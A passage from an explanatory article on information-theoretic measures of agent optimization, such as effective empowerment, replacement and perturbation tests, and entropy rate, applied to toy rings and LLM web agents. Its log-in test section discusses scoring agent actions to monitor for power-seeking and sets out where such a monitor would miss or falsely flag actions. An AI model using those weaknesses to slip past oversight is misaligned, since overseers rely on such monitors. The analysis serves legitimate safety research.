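and its average is the effective empowerment. Suppose the wanderer steps anticlockwise from cell 3, and the later state is simply the next one. Overall, 1/8 of next states are cell 2. Knowing that the agent was in cell 3 raises the probability to 1/3, which gives a score of 1.42 bits. Knowing the action as well raises it to 1, which gives 3 bits. The difference is 1.58 bits, the value found earlier. For the seeker, the current cell already determines the action, so the two scores are equal and the difference is 0.

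The subtraction is also a weak point. Training only compares the candidates in a batch with each other, so adding the same amount to all 256 scores for a given state and action doesn't affect the training objective. These arbitrary amounts need not cancel in the subtraction, and Song and colleagues acknowledge some leftover bias. The estimate can be too high or too low, and can even be negative, although true effective empowerment never is. Song and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound, but it is the difference between two scores, and only the training objective for each score is a lower bound on an amount of information.

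### Games with checkable answers

Song and colleagues first tried the method on two text-based games. In Gridworld, the agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes and tries to reach a random square. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, so there are 81 possible arrangements. Both games are small enough to estimate effective empowerment directly by counting transitions.

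EELMA's values for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly computed values. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures order everything the same way and −1 if their orders are opposite.) The values were also sensible. They were low when boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could push the boxes. The averages were closer in Gridworld (0.15 bits against 0.13) than in Hanoi (0.22 against 0.30).

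In a harder test, a small language model reworded each state in many different ways. Counting then failed, and its Gridworld average fell to 0.01 bits. If nearly every description is unique, the log contains only one action from each, so counting cannot compare different actions from the same description. EELMA's average stayed at 0.16 bits in Gridworld but fell to 0.03 in Hanoi, a tenth of the directly computed value. Some of the rewordings had garbled the positions of the disks, which may explain part of the fall. Web pages also vary in wording and structure, and there is no directly computed value to check their estimates against.

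The researchers then varied the agents and compared effective empowerment with reward. Removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting lowered the effective empowerment score from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Hanoi. Letting the agent see its previous three steps raised the Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but two other model families showed no clear pattern with size. Across these variations, agents with higher scores generally earned more reward.

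Adding boxes or disks made the games harder, and agents earned less reward. Their effective empowerment also fell further below the maximum the environment allowed, meaning that they used a smaller share of the control available to them. The researchers computed this maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

These results are consistent with those for the mistaken seekers in the previous section, because here the goal changed from run to run. In Gridworld, the recorded state contains the positions of the agent and the boxes but not the goal. A competent agent therefore resembles the retargeted seeker, whose steps look varied to an observer who doesn't know its target. An incompetent agent tends to repeat itself or attempt illegal moves, which have no effect.

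Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the link, adapted from earlier work on assistive agents. They assume that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent chooses action sequences with probability proportional to the exponential of their expected reward. Under these assumptions, effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward, but a low score does not imply low reward. Real web tasks do not spread rewards evenly, so the link has to be tested.

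### Websites and customer service

The main test used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on a code-hosting site (GitLab), a discussion site (Reddit), a shop, and the shop's administration pages. They also ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agent talks to a simulated customer and calls tools, for instance to look up or change an order.

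They compared each measure with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. Each point in the comparison is one model in one domain, which makes 16 points for WebArena and six for τ-bench. The rank correlations were:

| Measure | τ-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Share of visited states that are distinct | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
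| Length of run | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

Effective empowerment did best in both columns, but the evidence is weak. If there were no real relationship and the points were independent, correlations at least as far from 0 as 0.39 with 16 points and 0.71 with six points would each occur about one time in seven. But the points are not independent, because they share models and websites. Song and colleagues call the τ-bench values descriptive.

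Correlations within single websites look stronger, but each is based on only three points. For the three OpenAI models, effective empowerment and discounted reward had ordinary correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages. With three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.94, positive or negative, about one time in five.

The result also depends on the choice of reward. The model o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o on three of the four sites, yet its effective empowerment was lower on all four. Discounted reward favours GPT-4o because o3 usually took more steps to succeed. Across the twelve points for the OpenAI models, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.43 between effective empowerment and discounted reward, but only 0.10 between effective empowerment and plain success rate. Effective empowerment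 may therefore have tracked efficiency in WebArena more than the ability to finish a task.

### When varied behaviour is a sign of incompetence

In τ-bench, visitation entropy had a correlation of −0.71 with reward, which is relevant to whether narrowing indicates competence. The better models visited a less varied set of states because they made fewer distinct tool calls. This pattern came mainly from the retail tasks, where scores were close to the minimum and the smaller models tried many different invalid calls without completing more tasks. In WebArena, visitation entropy had a weak positive correlation with reward.

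*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) similarly points out that an agent that relies on few tools may have specialized appropriately, while one that uses many may be exploring widely or may be unable to tell which tool it needs.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a related pattern in newer models. He gave four models 200 questions that required searching for and combining information, ran each question ten times, and counted the distinct sequences of actions:

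| Model | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% |

The pattern also held within each model. A model was right 82–87% of the time on questions where it followed at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where it followed four or more. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both errors and varied behaviour. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship remained clear for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude, which answered most questions correctly and consistently.

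Mehta's comparison has an advantage over a pooled entropy because it only compares runs of the same task. Earlier, the same restriction distinguished the retargeted seeker from an agent that never moves. But the comparison does not show whether the agent narrows to the right states. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where it behaved consistently, reliably following a path to the wrong answer.

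The count also depends on how different two sequences must be to count as distinct. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tool calls in ten runs, but many of these use nearly the same tools in a slightly different order. The paper also finds that more consistent behaviour goes with more correct results.

### Influence over things that do not matter

Effective empowerment failed in three ways, each of which illustrates a different gap between influence and competence.

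On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test copy of Reddit for outside websites in 43 of 106 runs, more than twice as often as any other model. Most of these visits were to the real Reddit, which the model had apparently confused with the copy. It did not do the tasks well, but its effective empowerment was high because choosing whether to stay on the copy or leave strongly affects which pages come next.

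In the τ-bench retail tasks, the weaker models' varied mistakes counted as influence. An invalid tool call can return an error message that depends on the call, so the action predicts the text that follows, but the agent controls only the wording of the message. If the state were defined as the shop's records instead of the text on the screen, an invalid call would not change the state and should add nothing to the influence score. This definition would also lower the weaker models' visitation entropy.

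In the shopping tasks, GPT-4o-mini unexpectedly had the lowest effective empowerment of the three OpenAI models, 0.50 bits, and the highest discounted reward. GPT-4o scored 0.69 bits and earned slightly less. A typical task was to find the price range of a type of printer, which requires comparing numbers after reaching the right pages. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning, rather than navigation, limited the agents' performance. Effective empowerment would not detect this, because an agent that misreads the right page has had the same influence on the website as one that reads it correctly.

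The outside websites and the error messages are examples of a general problem that Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn about in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, which is that an agent can gain empowerment by changing variables that are controllable but meaningless. When they trained agents in a version of Crafter, they therefore counted only control over the inventory, while still letting the agents see everything else. A researcher could do the same with a language-model agent by counting only changes to files, orders or accounts. This would deal with the error messages, but the researcher would have to decide in advance what matters, and avoiding that decision was much of the appeal of a measure without goals.

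### The log-in test

One of the project's original aims was to monitor for power-seeking, and an early outline, *EELMA* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), proposed a practical system for doing so. The finished study includes one experiment on this. The researchers turned off automatic log-in on the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without the memory, GPT-4o failed on all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 runs even with the memory.

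Typing valid log-in details had an average score of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The difference is large relative to chance, and the estimator had not been given any information that logging in was important. This is reasonable evidence that EELMA can distinguish an action that opens up part of a website from one that the website rejects.

The result is much weaker evidence that the score could serve as an alarm. On the ordinary administration tasks, where log-in was automatic, GPT-4o's score averaged 0.455 bits over all its actions. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but a threshold low enough to catch a typical log-in might also flag much of the agent's routine browsing. Group averages don't show how many log-ins an alarm would catch or how often it would go off falsely.

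The breakdown by field is also puzzling. Averaged over individual actions, valid usernames scored 0.448 bits and valid passwords only 0.210, even though the password completes the log-in. Invalid usernames scored 0.170, almost as much as valid passwords, but there were only 22 of them. Invalid passwords scored −0.152. With enough data, the average for any given action would approach a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative, so the estimation error in that group is at least 0.152 bits, most of the average score for valid passwords.

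A more basic difficulty is that the score for an action measures how much the action changed the probabilities of later states, not whether it left the agent with more options. For example, an agent might be in cell 3 of the ring with the pit in cell 4, choosing evenly among its actions. Stepping into the pit would score 1.58 bits for the next state, as much as any other step, even though the agent would lose all its options. A monitor could at most use large scores to choose which actions to check for a gain of access, and would then have to compare what the agent could do before and after each one.

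The experiment also did not test whether an agent would seek access it had not been offered. The instructions told the agent where to find the passwords, and it had to log in to do its assigned tasks. Finding the passwords took some competence, but the agent was following instructions when it looked for them.

### Weaker models and later uses

Most of the models in the study date from 2024, and the agents usually failed the web tasks. None of the three OpenAI models completed more than 18% of the tasks on any site. Among such agents, a higher effective empowerment score may largely reflect getting stuck less often. Current agents are far more capable, and one that nearly always succeeds may settle on a single efficient route for each task. Its effective empowerment could then fall as it improved further, unless the variety of its tasks kept the score up. The study tested no agents this capable,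 so its results don't show whether this happens.

The estimates also vary between training runs of the estimator. On the administration pages, o3's average was slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini's (0.362 bits against 0.356), but GPT-4o-mini's estimate was higher in two of the three runs. Differences of this size can easily change a rank correlation based on a few models.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication on newer language models. The closest later use is in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, which adapts the method to simulated robots with continuous actions. On a maze and a ball-pushing task, the adapted method produced a reasonable but noisy map of empowerment that captured only the coarser features. It did better than three other methods adapted for comparison, one of which gave almost every state the highest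 possible score.

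## Separating the agent's steering from an environment that settles by itself

The seeker and the drain produce the same paths from the same starts, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to find out how the environment responds to actions. The researcher can replace the agent's policy with another, check whether the agent had enough information about its position to account for the narrowing, or disturb the system and watch whether it recovers. Each test misses some cases, most obviously those in which an agent gets the environment to narrow the states for it.

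### Putting another policy in the agent's place

The replacement test runs the baseline policy in the agent's own environment, from the same starts. Replacing the seeker with the wanderer raises the long-run occupancy entropy from 0 to 3 bits, so the seeker's policy caused the narrowing. With the wanderer in the drain, the entropy stays at 0, so the drain narrows the states by itself. The test uses the same measure as before, the entropy reduction against baseline, but the researcher must be able to run the environment again, because a log of past visits is not enough.

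Many environments fall between these extremes. Suppose the floor carries the agent one cell towards cell 0 on a random half of the steps, whatever action the agent takes, and doesn't move it on the rest. The seeker still ends with 0 bits of entropy, but the wanderer now ends with 1.78 bits instead of 3. Of the 3 bits between the seeker and a uniform distribution, the floor would have removed 1.22 anyway, and the seeker's policy accounts for the other 1.78. This split attributes to the environment all the narrowing that occurs under random actions, which seems right if the question is what the agent added.

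Switching a controller off is a version of the same test. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, did this with the logistic map, a simple formula whose output jumps chaotically when each result is fed back in as the next input. Their controller adjusted the formula slightly whenever the value came near a target. It held the value close to the target from step 50 to step 150, and the chaotic jumps returned as soon as they switched it off.

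Passing the replacement test shows that the policy matters, but not that the agent responds to where it is. An agent might always start in cell 4, take four clockwise steps and then stay there, without ever checking its position. Its long-run reduction against the wanderer would be 3 bits, the same as the seeker's.

### Acting without looking

Engineers call this *open-loop control*, meaning that the controller acts without information about the current state, as a heater on a timer does. In *closed-loop control*, the controller's actions depend on that information, as a thermostat's do.

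A stricter replacement can separate the two by replaying the agent's actions from one run after a different, randomly chosen start. On the ordinary ring, a fixed sequence of actions moves the agent by the same amount from any of the eight cells, so the final cell is still uniformly distributed and has 3 bits of entropy. The seeker no longer succeeds because its actions don't match its position. In the drain, replayed actions work as well as any others.

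Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim using open-loop control, which moved their joints in fixed rhythms that ignored the robot's state. They tuned about a dozen numbers per robot. Over five standard tasks, this method did about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, though worse than soft actor-critic. A standard motor controller still compared the desired joint positions with the actual ones to compute forces, so the control was not completely open-loop. A regular gait is therefore weak evidence that an agent is using its senses to stay on course, because much of the stability can come from the body and the ground.

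### How much a bit of information can remove

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can gain by looking. Let $X$ be the state, $C$ the controller's action and $X'$ the next state. The entropy that a closed-loop controller removes in one step satisfies

$$H(X) - H(X') \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The last term is the mutual information between the state and the action, which measures how much the agent's action depends on its current state. The term before it is the most entropy the agent could remove by applying a single action regardless of the state, given the best choice of action and starting distribution of states.

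The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's later paper is short:

1. Look only at the occasions when the controller picks a particular action $c$. On those occasions the state has the distribution $p(x \mid c)$, and the controller does the same thing every time, so it is acting blindly on that distribution. It can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, which means that $H(X' \mid c) \ge H(X \mid c) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
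2. Averaging over the actions gives $H(X' \mid C) \ge H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
3. Forgetting which action the controller took can only add uncertainty, so $H(X') \ge H(X' \mid C)$.
4. Therefore $H(X) - H(X') \le H(X) - H(X \mid C) + \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, and $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is the mutual information $I(X;C)$.

Their example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without reading the bit, the controller can't reduce its entropy, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whether or not it flips the bit. If it reads the bit first and flips it only when it is 1, the result is always 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller has 0.53 bits of information, the result is 0 with probability 0.9, and the entropy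 falls by the same amount as the information it has.

The ordinary ring works the same way. Stepping clockwise, stepping anticlockwise and staying each map the eight cells to eight different cells, so taking the same action in every cell removes no entropy. From a uniformly random start, the seeker steps clockwise from four cells, anticlockwise from three and stays in one, so its first action carries 1.41 bits of information about its position. After that step, cell 0 has probability 3/8 and five other cells have 1/8 each, which lowers the entropy by 0.59 bits, from 3 to 2.41.

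The remaining 0.81 bits are the information that the action carries about the *new* cell, the same figure as for the drain in an earlier section. When every action is a permutation, the entropy removed always equals the information the action carries about the old cell minus the information it carries about the new one.

In the drain, the first step also removes 0.59 bits, and four steps remove all 3, even though the agent has no information about its position. The theorem allows this because the floor moves an agent in cell 7, 0 or 1 to the same cell. Touchette and Lloyd call such many-to-one transitions dissipative. If the agent were equally likely to start in any of those three cells, one step would remove 1.58 bits without any observation.

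This suggests using the theorem as a test. If an agent's states narrow by more bits than its actions carry about its position, the excess must come from transitions that merge states. If they narrow by no more than that, merging transitions may still be responsible. For example, an agent in the drain that picks its actions by the seeker's rule has 1.41 bits of information on its first step that make no difference. Trained agents can have useless information too. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one of a robot's sensors, soft actor-critic's performance fell quickly, but an agent they had trained with noise on that sensor did well, so the first agent's actions had depended on a signal it did not need.

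In some environments, states spread out by themselves, so the blind term is negative. For the chaotic map, every available adjustment increases the uncertainty about the value, so a controller must keep receiving information just to stop the entropy from rising. The Tetris player in an earlier section was in a similar position. Low entropy in such an environment is much better evidence of steering than low entropy in one that might settle by itself.

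### Several steps, and aims other than narrowing

The theorem covers one step and is hard to extend to several because an agent's observations overlap. After one clockwise step, for example, a seeker already has some idea of where it is before it looks again. In *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, Bania (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the summed bound, not that every strategy does.

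*Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) deals with this by counting, at each step, only the information that the earlier actions did not already contain. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, give the total as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M} I(X_k;C_k \mid C_{k-1},\dots,C_1)$$

For the seeker on the ring, the accounts come out as follows:

| Step | Entropy removed (bits) | Information about the current cell (bits) | New information (bits) |
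|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.00 | 4.81 | 3.00 |

The last column shows that the seeker wastes none of its information, although adding up the middle column would suggest that it wastes more than a third. On the third step, it removes more entropy than it gains in information, because it is still using what it learned earlier.

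The theorem also assumes that the agent aims for low entropy. An agent that walks to cell 4 by mistake and stays there can have the same accounts as the seeker. Bania extends the bound to other aims by replacing entropy with the expected value of any cost function. The improvement over the best open-loop strategy is then at most some function of the information between states and actions, and that function is 0 when the information is 0. In general the bound is weak, because the proof defines the function as the largest improvement available for a given amount of information. It does show that an agent needs some information to beat every open-loop strategy.

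The limit is tighter for particular problems. Suppose a position is normally distributed around a target with variance 1, and a controller reads it through a sensor with noise of variance 1 and then moves it once. Without the sensor, the controller can do no better than leave the position alone, which gives an average squared error of 1. Moving it back by half the measured deviation from the target cuts the error to 0.5, the lowest the sensor allows. This uses half a bit of information, and Bania's result implies that no strategy with that much information can do better.

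### Disturbing the system

Flint's definition of an optimizing system suggests testing whether a system still reaches its targets after it is disturbed. This test needs neither a baseline nor an estimate of information. The system's basin is the set of starting points from which it reaches its targets. The ball in the valley recovers from a push, but a boulder can stop it. With the robot's help, the ball also gets past the boulder, so its basin is larger.

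On the ring, the researcher might disturb the agent by moving it to a random cell. The seeker and the agent in the drain both then return to cell 0 in two steps on average and four at most, so the perturbation test does not distinguish these two systems if the researcher disturbs only the agent's position. The test does detect the agent that takes four clockwise steps from cell 4 without observing its position. If the researcher moves that agent one cell along, it ends one cell away from its usual place and stays there.

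Researchers have run tests of this kind on trained agents for years, usually to see how well the agents generalize. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways to run them. The tester can make the agent take a few random actions midway through a run, put it into a situation that another agent or a human player reached, or edit the game itself to create situations that no player could reach.

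They tried the last method on Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid for the first time. When they marked a single line as already travelled, the agent was at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. The agent had played well from its usual start, and the states it visited from there would have looked like those of a strong optimizer. In Flint's terms, its basin was small. The result is from 2018 and is weak evidence about how more recent agents would do, but it shows why success from the usual start is not enough to establish that an agent is a strong optimizer.

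*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more recent procedure that comes close to mapping a basin. The agents follow written instructions, such as picking up a key, in a simulated building. The researchers first run an agent 100 times to find which rooms are reachable. They then place the test agent at ten random positions in each of those rooms and record how often it succeeds on the first attempt. Rooms that the first agent never entered stay untested, so the true basin could be larger or have gaps that the procedure misses.

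The kind of disturbance matters as much as the number of trials. Raffin and colleagues pushed their simulated robots in random directions about 50 times per episode, and separately made a sensor fail. The sensor failure badly affected soft actor-critic but not the open-loop rhythms, which did worse when the robots were pushed. Testing only one of these disturbances would give the wrong idea of which controller was robust.

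### Changing the target

Flint also asks whether a small change to a system would make it pursue a different target just as effectively. This property, *retargetability*, separates the ball from the ball with a robot. An engineer can send the ball to another spot by changing a few settings in the robot's memory, but without the robot someone would have to reshape the valley. (The same word appears in theorems about power-seeking, which a later section covers.)

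It also separates the seeker from the drain, provided that the researcher changes only the agent. Replacing "cell 0" with "cell 5" in the seeker's rule sends it to cell 5, while changing the policy in the drain has no effect. The change must be limited to the agent because the floor might be retargetable too. If the drain had a dial that set its lowest point, turning the dial would move the target, and the steering would come from the floor and whoever set the dial.

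In a neural network, nobody knows in advance which values encode the target, or whether any do. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) looked for such values in an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The researchers identified channels (groups of values inside the network) that seemed to track the cheese, then edited them to send the agent to other squares. They scored each edit by how probable it made the path to the chosen square, on a normalized scale. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing a single channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all the identified channels gave 0.695.

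Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing the network, so the researchers concluded that they had not found all the relevant parts of the network. Retargeting also became harder as the mazes grew. The successful edits are still good evidence that the agent's narrowing came from something inside the agent that could have directed it elsewhere. A failed edit would have been much harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the agent has no target or that the researchers had edited the wrong values.

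### Agents that let the environment do the work

An agent whose goal is to reach the bottom of a hill can move to a slope and stop acting. Gravity then carries it down, and from that point the tests start to give different results.

Suppose the ring has a lever, and pulling it turns the ordinary floor into the drain for good. An agent pulls the lever on its first move and then acts at random. It ends in cell 0 every time, and the verdict of the replacement test depends on when the replacement happens and what replaces the agent:

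| Replacement | Long-run occupancy entropy (bits) | Apparent source of the narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive agent, from the start | 3 | The agent |
| Random agent that can pull the lever, from the start | 0 | The environment |
| Any agent, after the lever is pulled | 0 | The environment |

In the second row, a random agent choosing among four actions pulls the lever after four choices on average, so it soon ends up in cell 0 too. The information test also attributes none of the narrowing to the agent, because pulling the lever requires no knowledge of its position. Yet the agent did cause it, and an agent that regularly picks such levers could be a very effective optimizer. Replacing the agent with an inactive one from the start seems to give the best answer here. If a researcher starts recording only after the lever is pulled, the environment will appear to settle by itself.

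The lever can also let one bit of information remove more than one additional bit of entropy. Suppose one switch sends cells 0 to 3 to cell 0, a second sends cells 4 to 7 to cell 0, and each leaves the other cells alone. From a uniform start, pressing the better switch blindly removes 1.45 bits. An agent that knows only which half of the ring it is in has one bit of information, and it can remove all 3 bits by pressing the right switch. This is more than the 2.45 bits we get by adding its one bit of information to the blind result.

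This does not contradict the theorem, because the blind term uses the most favourable distribution of states. If the agent were equally likely to be in any of the five cells that end up in cell 0, the second switch would remove 2.32 bits. But a researcher who measured blind performance only from the actual start would conclude that the agent must have had at least 1.55 bits of information, when it had only one bit.

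Roboticists use the term *morphological computation* for work that the body and surroundings do in place of the controller. *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) set out to measure coordinated behaviour that no controller accounts for. In *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) applied such a measure to three simulated hoppers, which they had adjusted to reach the same height. The measure is $I(X';X \mid C)$, the information that the current state carries about the next one when the action is known. It was 7.2 bits for a realistic muscle and about 5.0 bits for both a simplified muscle and an electric motor. The realistic muscle's mechanics were doing work that a controller would otherwise have to do.

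The same quantity measures how much the next state depends on the current one, whether or not anything settles, so it does not detect drains. On the first step from a uniform start, with random actions, it is 3 bits on the ordinary ring and only 2.41 bits in the drain. It is higher on the ordinary ring because the next cell there depends completely on the current one, whereas the drain removes part of that dependence.

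The perturbation test is more useful here, because an agent that relies on a slope needs the slope to be there. *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity* (2022) makes this point about learning agents in general and gives the passive dynamic walker as the extreme case, a legged machine that walks down a gentle incline with no motor or controller and stops on level ground. If the researcher disables the slope and the agent finds another way down, the slope was only a means of getting there. If the agent fails, the researcher learns that it depended on the slope, but not whether it chose the slope.

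### Estimating how strongly an environment settles

In a large environment, nobody can list which transitions merge states. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to estimate something similar from recorded runs. The network gives every state a number $h(s)$, and training makes this number rise as much as possible, on average, from each state to the next. A penalty keeps the numbers from growing without limit. Where a change is as likely to go backwards as forwards, $h$ has no reason to rise. Where things happen that rarely reverse, the later states get higher values. (Comparing runs with their reversals also helps to identify cycles, the subject of the next section.)

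The runs used to learn $h$ have to come from a random policy. An agent skilled at repairing broken pots would produce runs in which pots become whole, and $h$ would then represent repair as the forward direction of time. Rahaman and colleagues call such policies "demonic". The seeker's policy is also demonic, because its runs on an ordinary floor look exactly like the drain's.

They tested the method in several small worlds:

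- In a room of vases that vanish when the agent walks into them, $h$ stayed level as the agent moved about and jumped by roughly the same amount for each vase.
- In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, $h$ rose sharply when a box went against a wall.
- For a car in a valley with friction, $h$ was highest with the car at rest at the bottom. Without friction, the car kept swinging back and forth and $h$ was nearly constant.

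For a small environment there is an exact solution. With a penalty on the squares of the values, $h(s)$ is proportional to the probability of being in state $s$ at the end of a run minus the probability of starting there. On the ring, with a constant of 1 and long runs of the wanderer, this gives:

| Floor and start | $h$ in cell 0 | $h$ in cell 4 | $h$ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, uniform start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
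| Drain, uniform start | 0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Ordinary, start in cell 4 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.125 |
| Drain, start in cell 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the results a researcher would want. In the third, the method finds an arrow of time on a floor that does not settle, because a random agent that starts in one place spreads out. In the last, it misses the drain completely because everything has settled before the run begins. The method is therefore most informative when runs start from many different states, as they did for the car.

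Adding a steadily rising clock to the vase world's state also distorted $h$, which partly followed the clock, although most of the jumps for broken vases remained visible. The vases vanish only because the agent walks into them, so $h$ mixes what the environment does by itself with the irreversible effects of random actions. Repeating the measurement with an inactive agent would separate the two. Since $h$ is not in bits, it is better for finding where an environment settles than for working out how much to subtract from an agent's entropy reduction.

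### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem accounts for the information an agent gets from observations while it acts. It treats the rule that turns observations into actions as given, but choosing a good rule requires knowing what each action does. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure that knowledge in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They prove that in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, which is 12.7 bits for eight states and three actions.

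They imagine an observer who knows the reward but nothing about how the environment works, and who therefore treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal. The argument has three parts:

1. There are $m^n$ deterministic policies, since each of the $n$ states allows $m$ choices. In all but a vanishing fraction of environments, exactly one of them is optimal.
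2. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Given any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they differ turns an environment in which the first is optimal into one in which the second is.
3. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a share of $1/m^n$, which is worth $\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$ bits.

The result holds for any non-constant reward that depends on the state, whether the agent maximizes a discounted sum, a long-run average or, with minor conditions, a total over a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has no memory and is exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave random policies, agents that see only part of the state, and nearly optimal agents for later work.

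The number does not help distinguish the seeker from the drain. In the drain, all 6,561 policies do equally well, so learning that one of them is optimal reveals nothing, but the drain is among the vanishing fraction of environments that the theorem excludes. If the actions even slightly affected where the floor carried the agent, there would typically be a single best policy again. Learning that policy would provide the full 12.7 bits on average over such environments, provided that relabelling the actions left the environments equally likely. The number of bits is the same whether choosing good actions makes an enormous difference or almost none. To find out how much difference it makes, a researcher still has to replace the agent's policy with another.

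## Separating goal pursuit from cycling

An agent that keeps moving may be patrolling, wandering or stuck. A patrolling agent and a wandering agent can both have 3 bits of occupancy entropy, so telling them apart requires a statistic that depends on the order of visits. Such statistics can reveal a loop and its direction, but finding out whether the loop serves a purpose usually requires an experiment.

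### Uncertainty about the next state

The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty about the next state given the past, in bits per step. In a Markov process only the current state matters, so the entropy rate is

$$h = -\sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s)\log_2 P(s'\mid s)$$

where $d$ is the long-run occupancy distribution and $P(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the agent's policy. The wanderer is equally likely to be in any of three cells after its next step, which gives $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. The patroller's next cell is certain, which gives 0.

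A low entropy rate indicates order, which may or may not come from a goal. The seeker and the agent in the drain also have an entropy rate of 0 once they settle. So does an agent that never moves, and its pooled occupancy entropy is also 3 bits.

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, rewarded agents for a low entropy rate so that people and other machines could anticipate them. On a simulated highway, a standard agent had an estimated rate of −0.88, and the agent with the strongest incentive to be predictable had a rate of −1.51 (these are differential entropies, which can be negative). The more predictable agent drove more slowly and stopped overtaking. At a roundabout, however, predictable agents kept a constant high speed, because most of the uncertainty came from the roundabout itself and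 they could reduce it by getting through quickly.

The training signal used by Jarne Ornia and colleagues leaves out the randomness of the agent's own choices. On the ring, where every action has only one possible outcome, the signal would be 0 even for the wanderer. This does no harm in training, because they prove that a deterministic policy that minimizes the signal also minimizes the true entropy rate. Comparing the wanderer with the patroller, however, requires the full entropy rate formula.

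### Flow around a loop

The *net probability flow* from one state to another is how often the agent makes that move, per step, minus how often it makes the reverse move:

$$J(s,s') = d(s)P(s'\mid s) - d(s')P(s\mid s')$$

The patroller moves from cell 3 to cell 4 on one step in eight and never moves back, so the flow is 0.125. The wanderer moves in each direction on one step in 24, so the flow is 0. When every flow is 0, the process satisfies *detailed balance*, and a long recording of it has the same statistics whether played forwards or backwards.

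*Entropy production* combines the flows into one number. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies of the moves and the frequencies of their reversals:

$$\sigma = \sum_{s,s'} d(s)P(s'\mid s)\log_2\frac{d(s)P(s'\mid s)}{d(s')P(s\mid s')}$$

The name comes from thermodynamics, but here the quantity measures only how different a sequence is from its reversal. Suppose a noisy patroller steps clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. It visits all cells equally often, so the occupancies cancel, leaving

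$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 2.54 \text{ bits per step}$$

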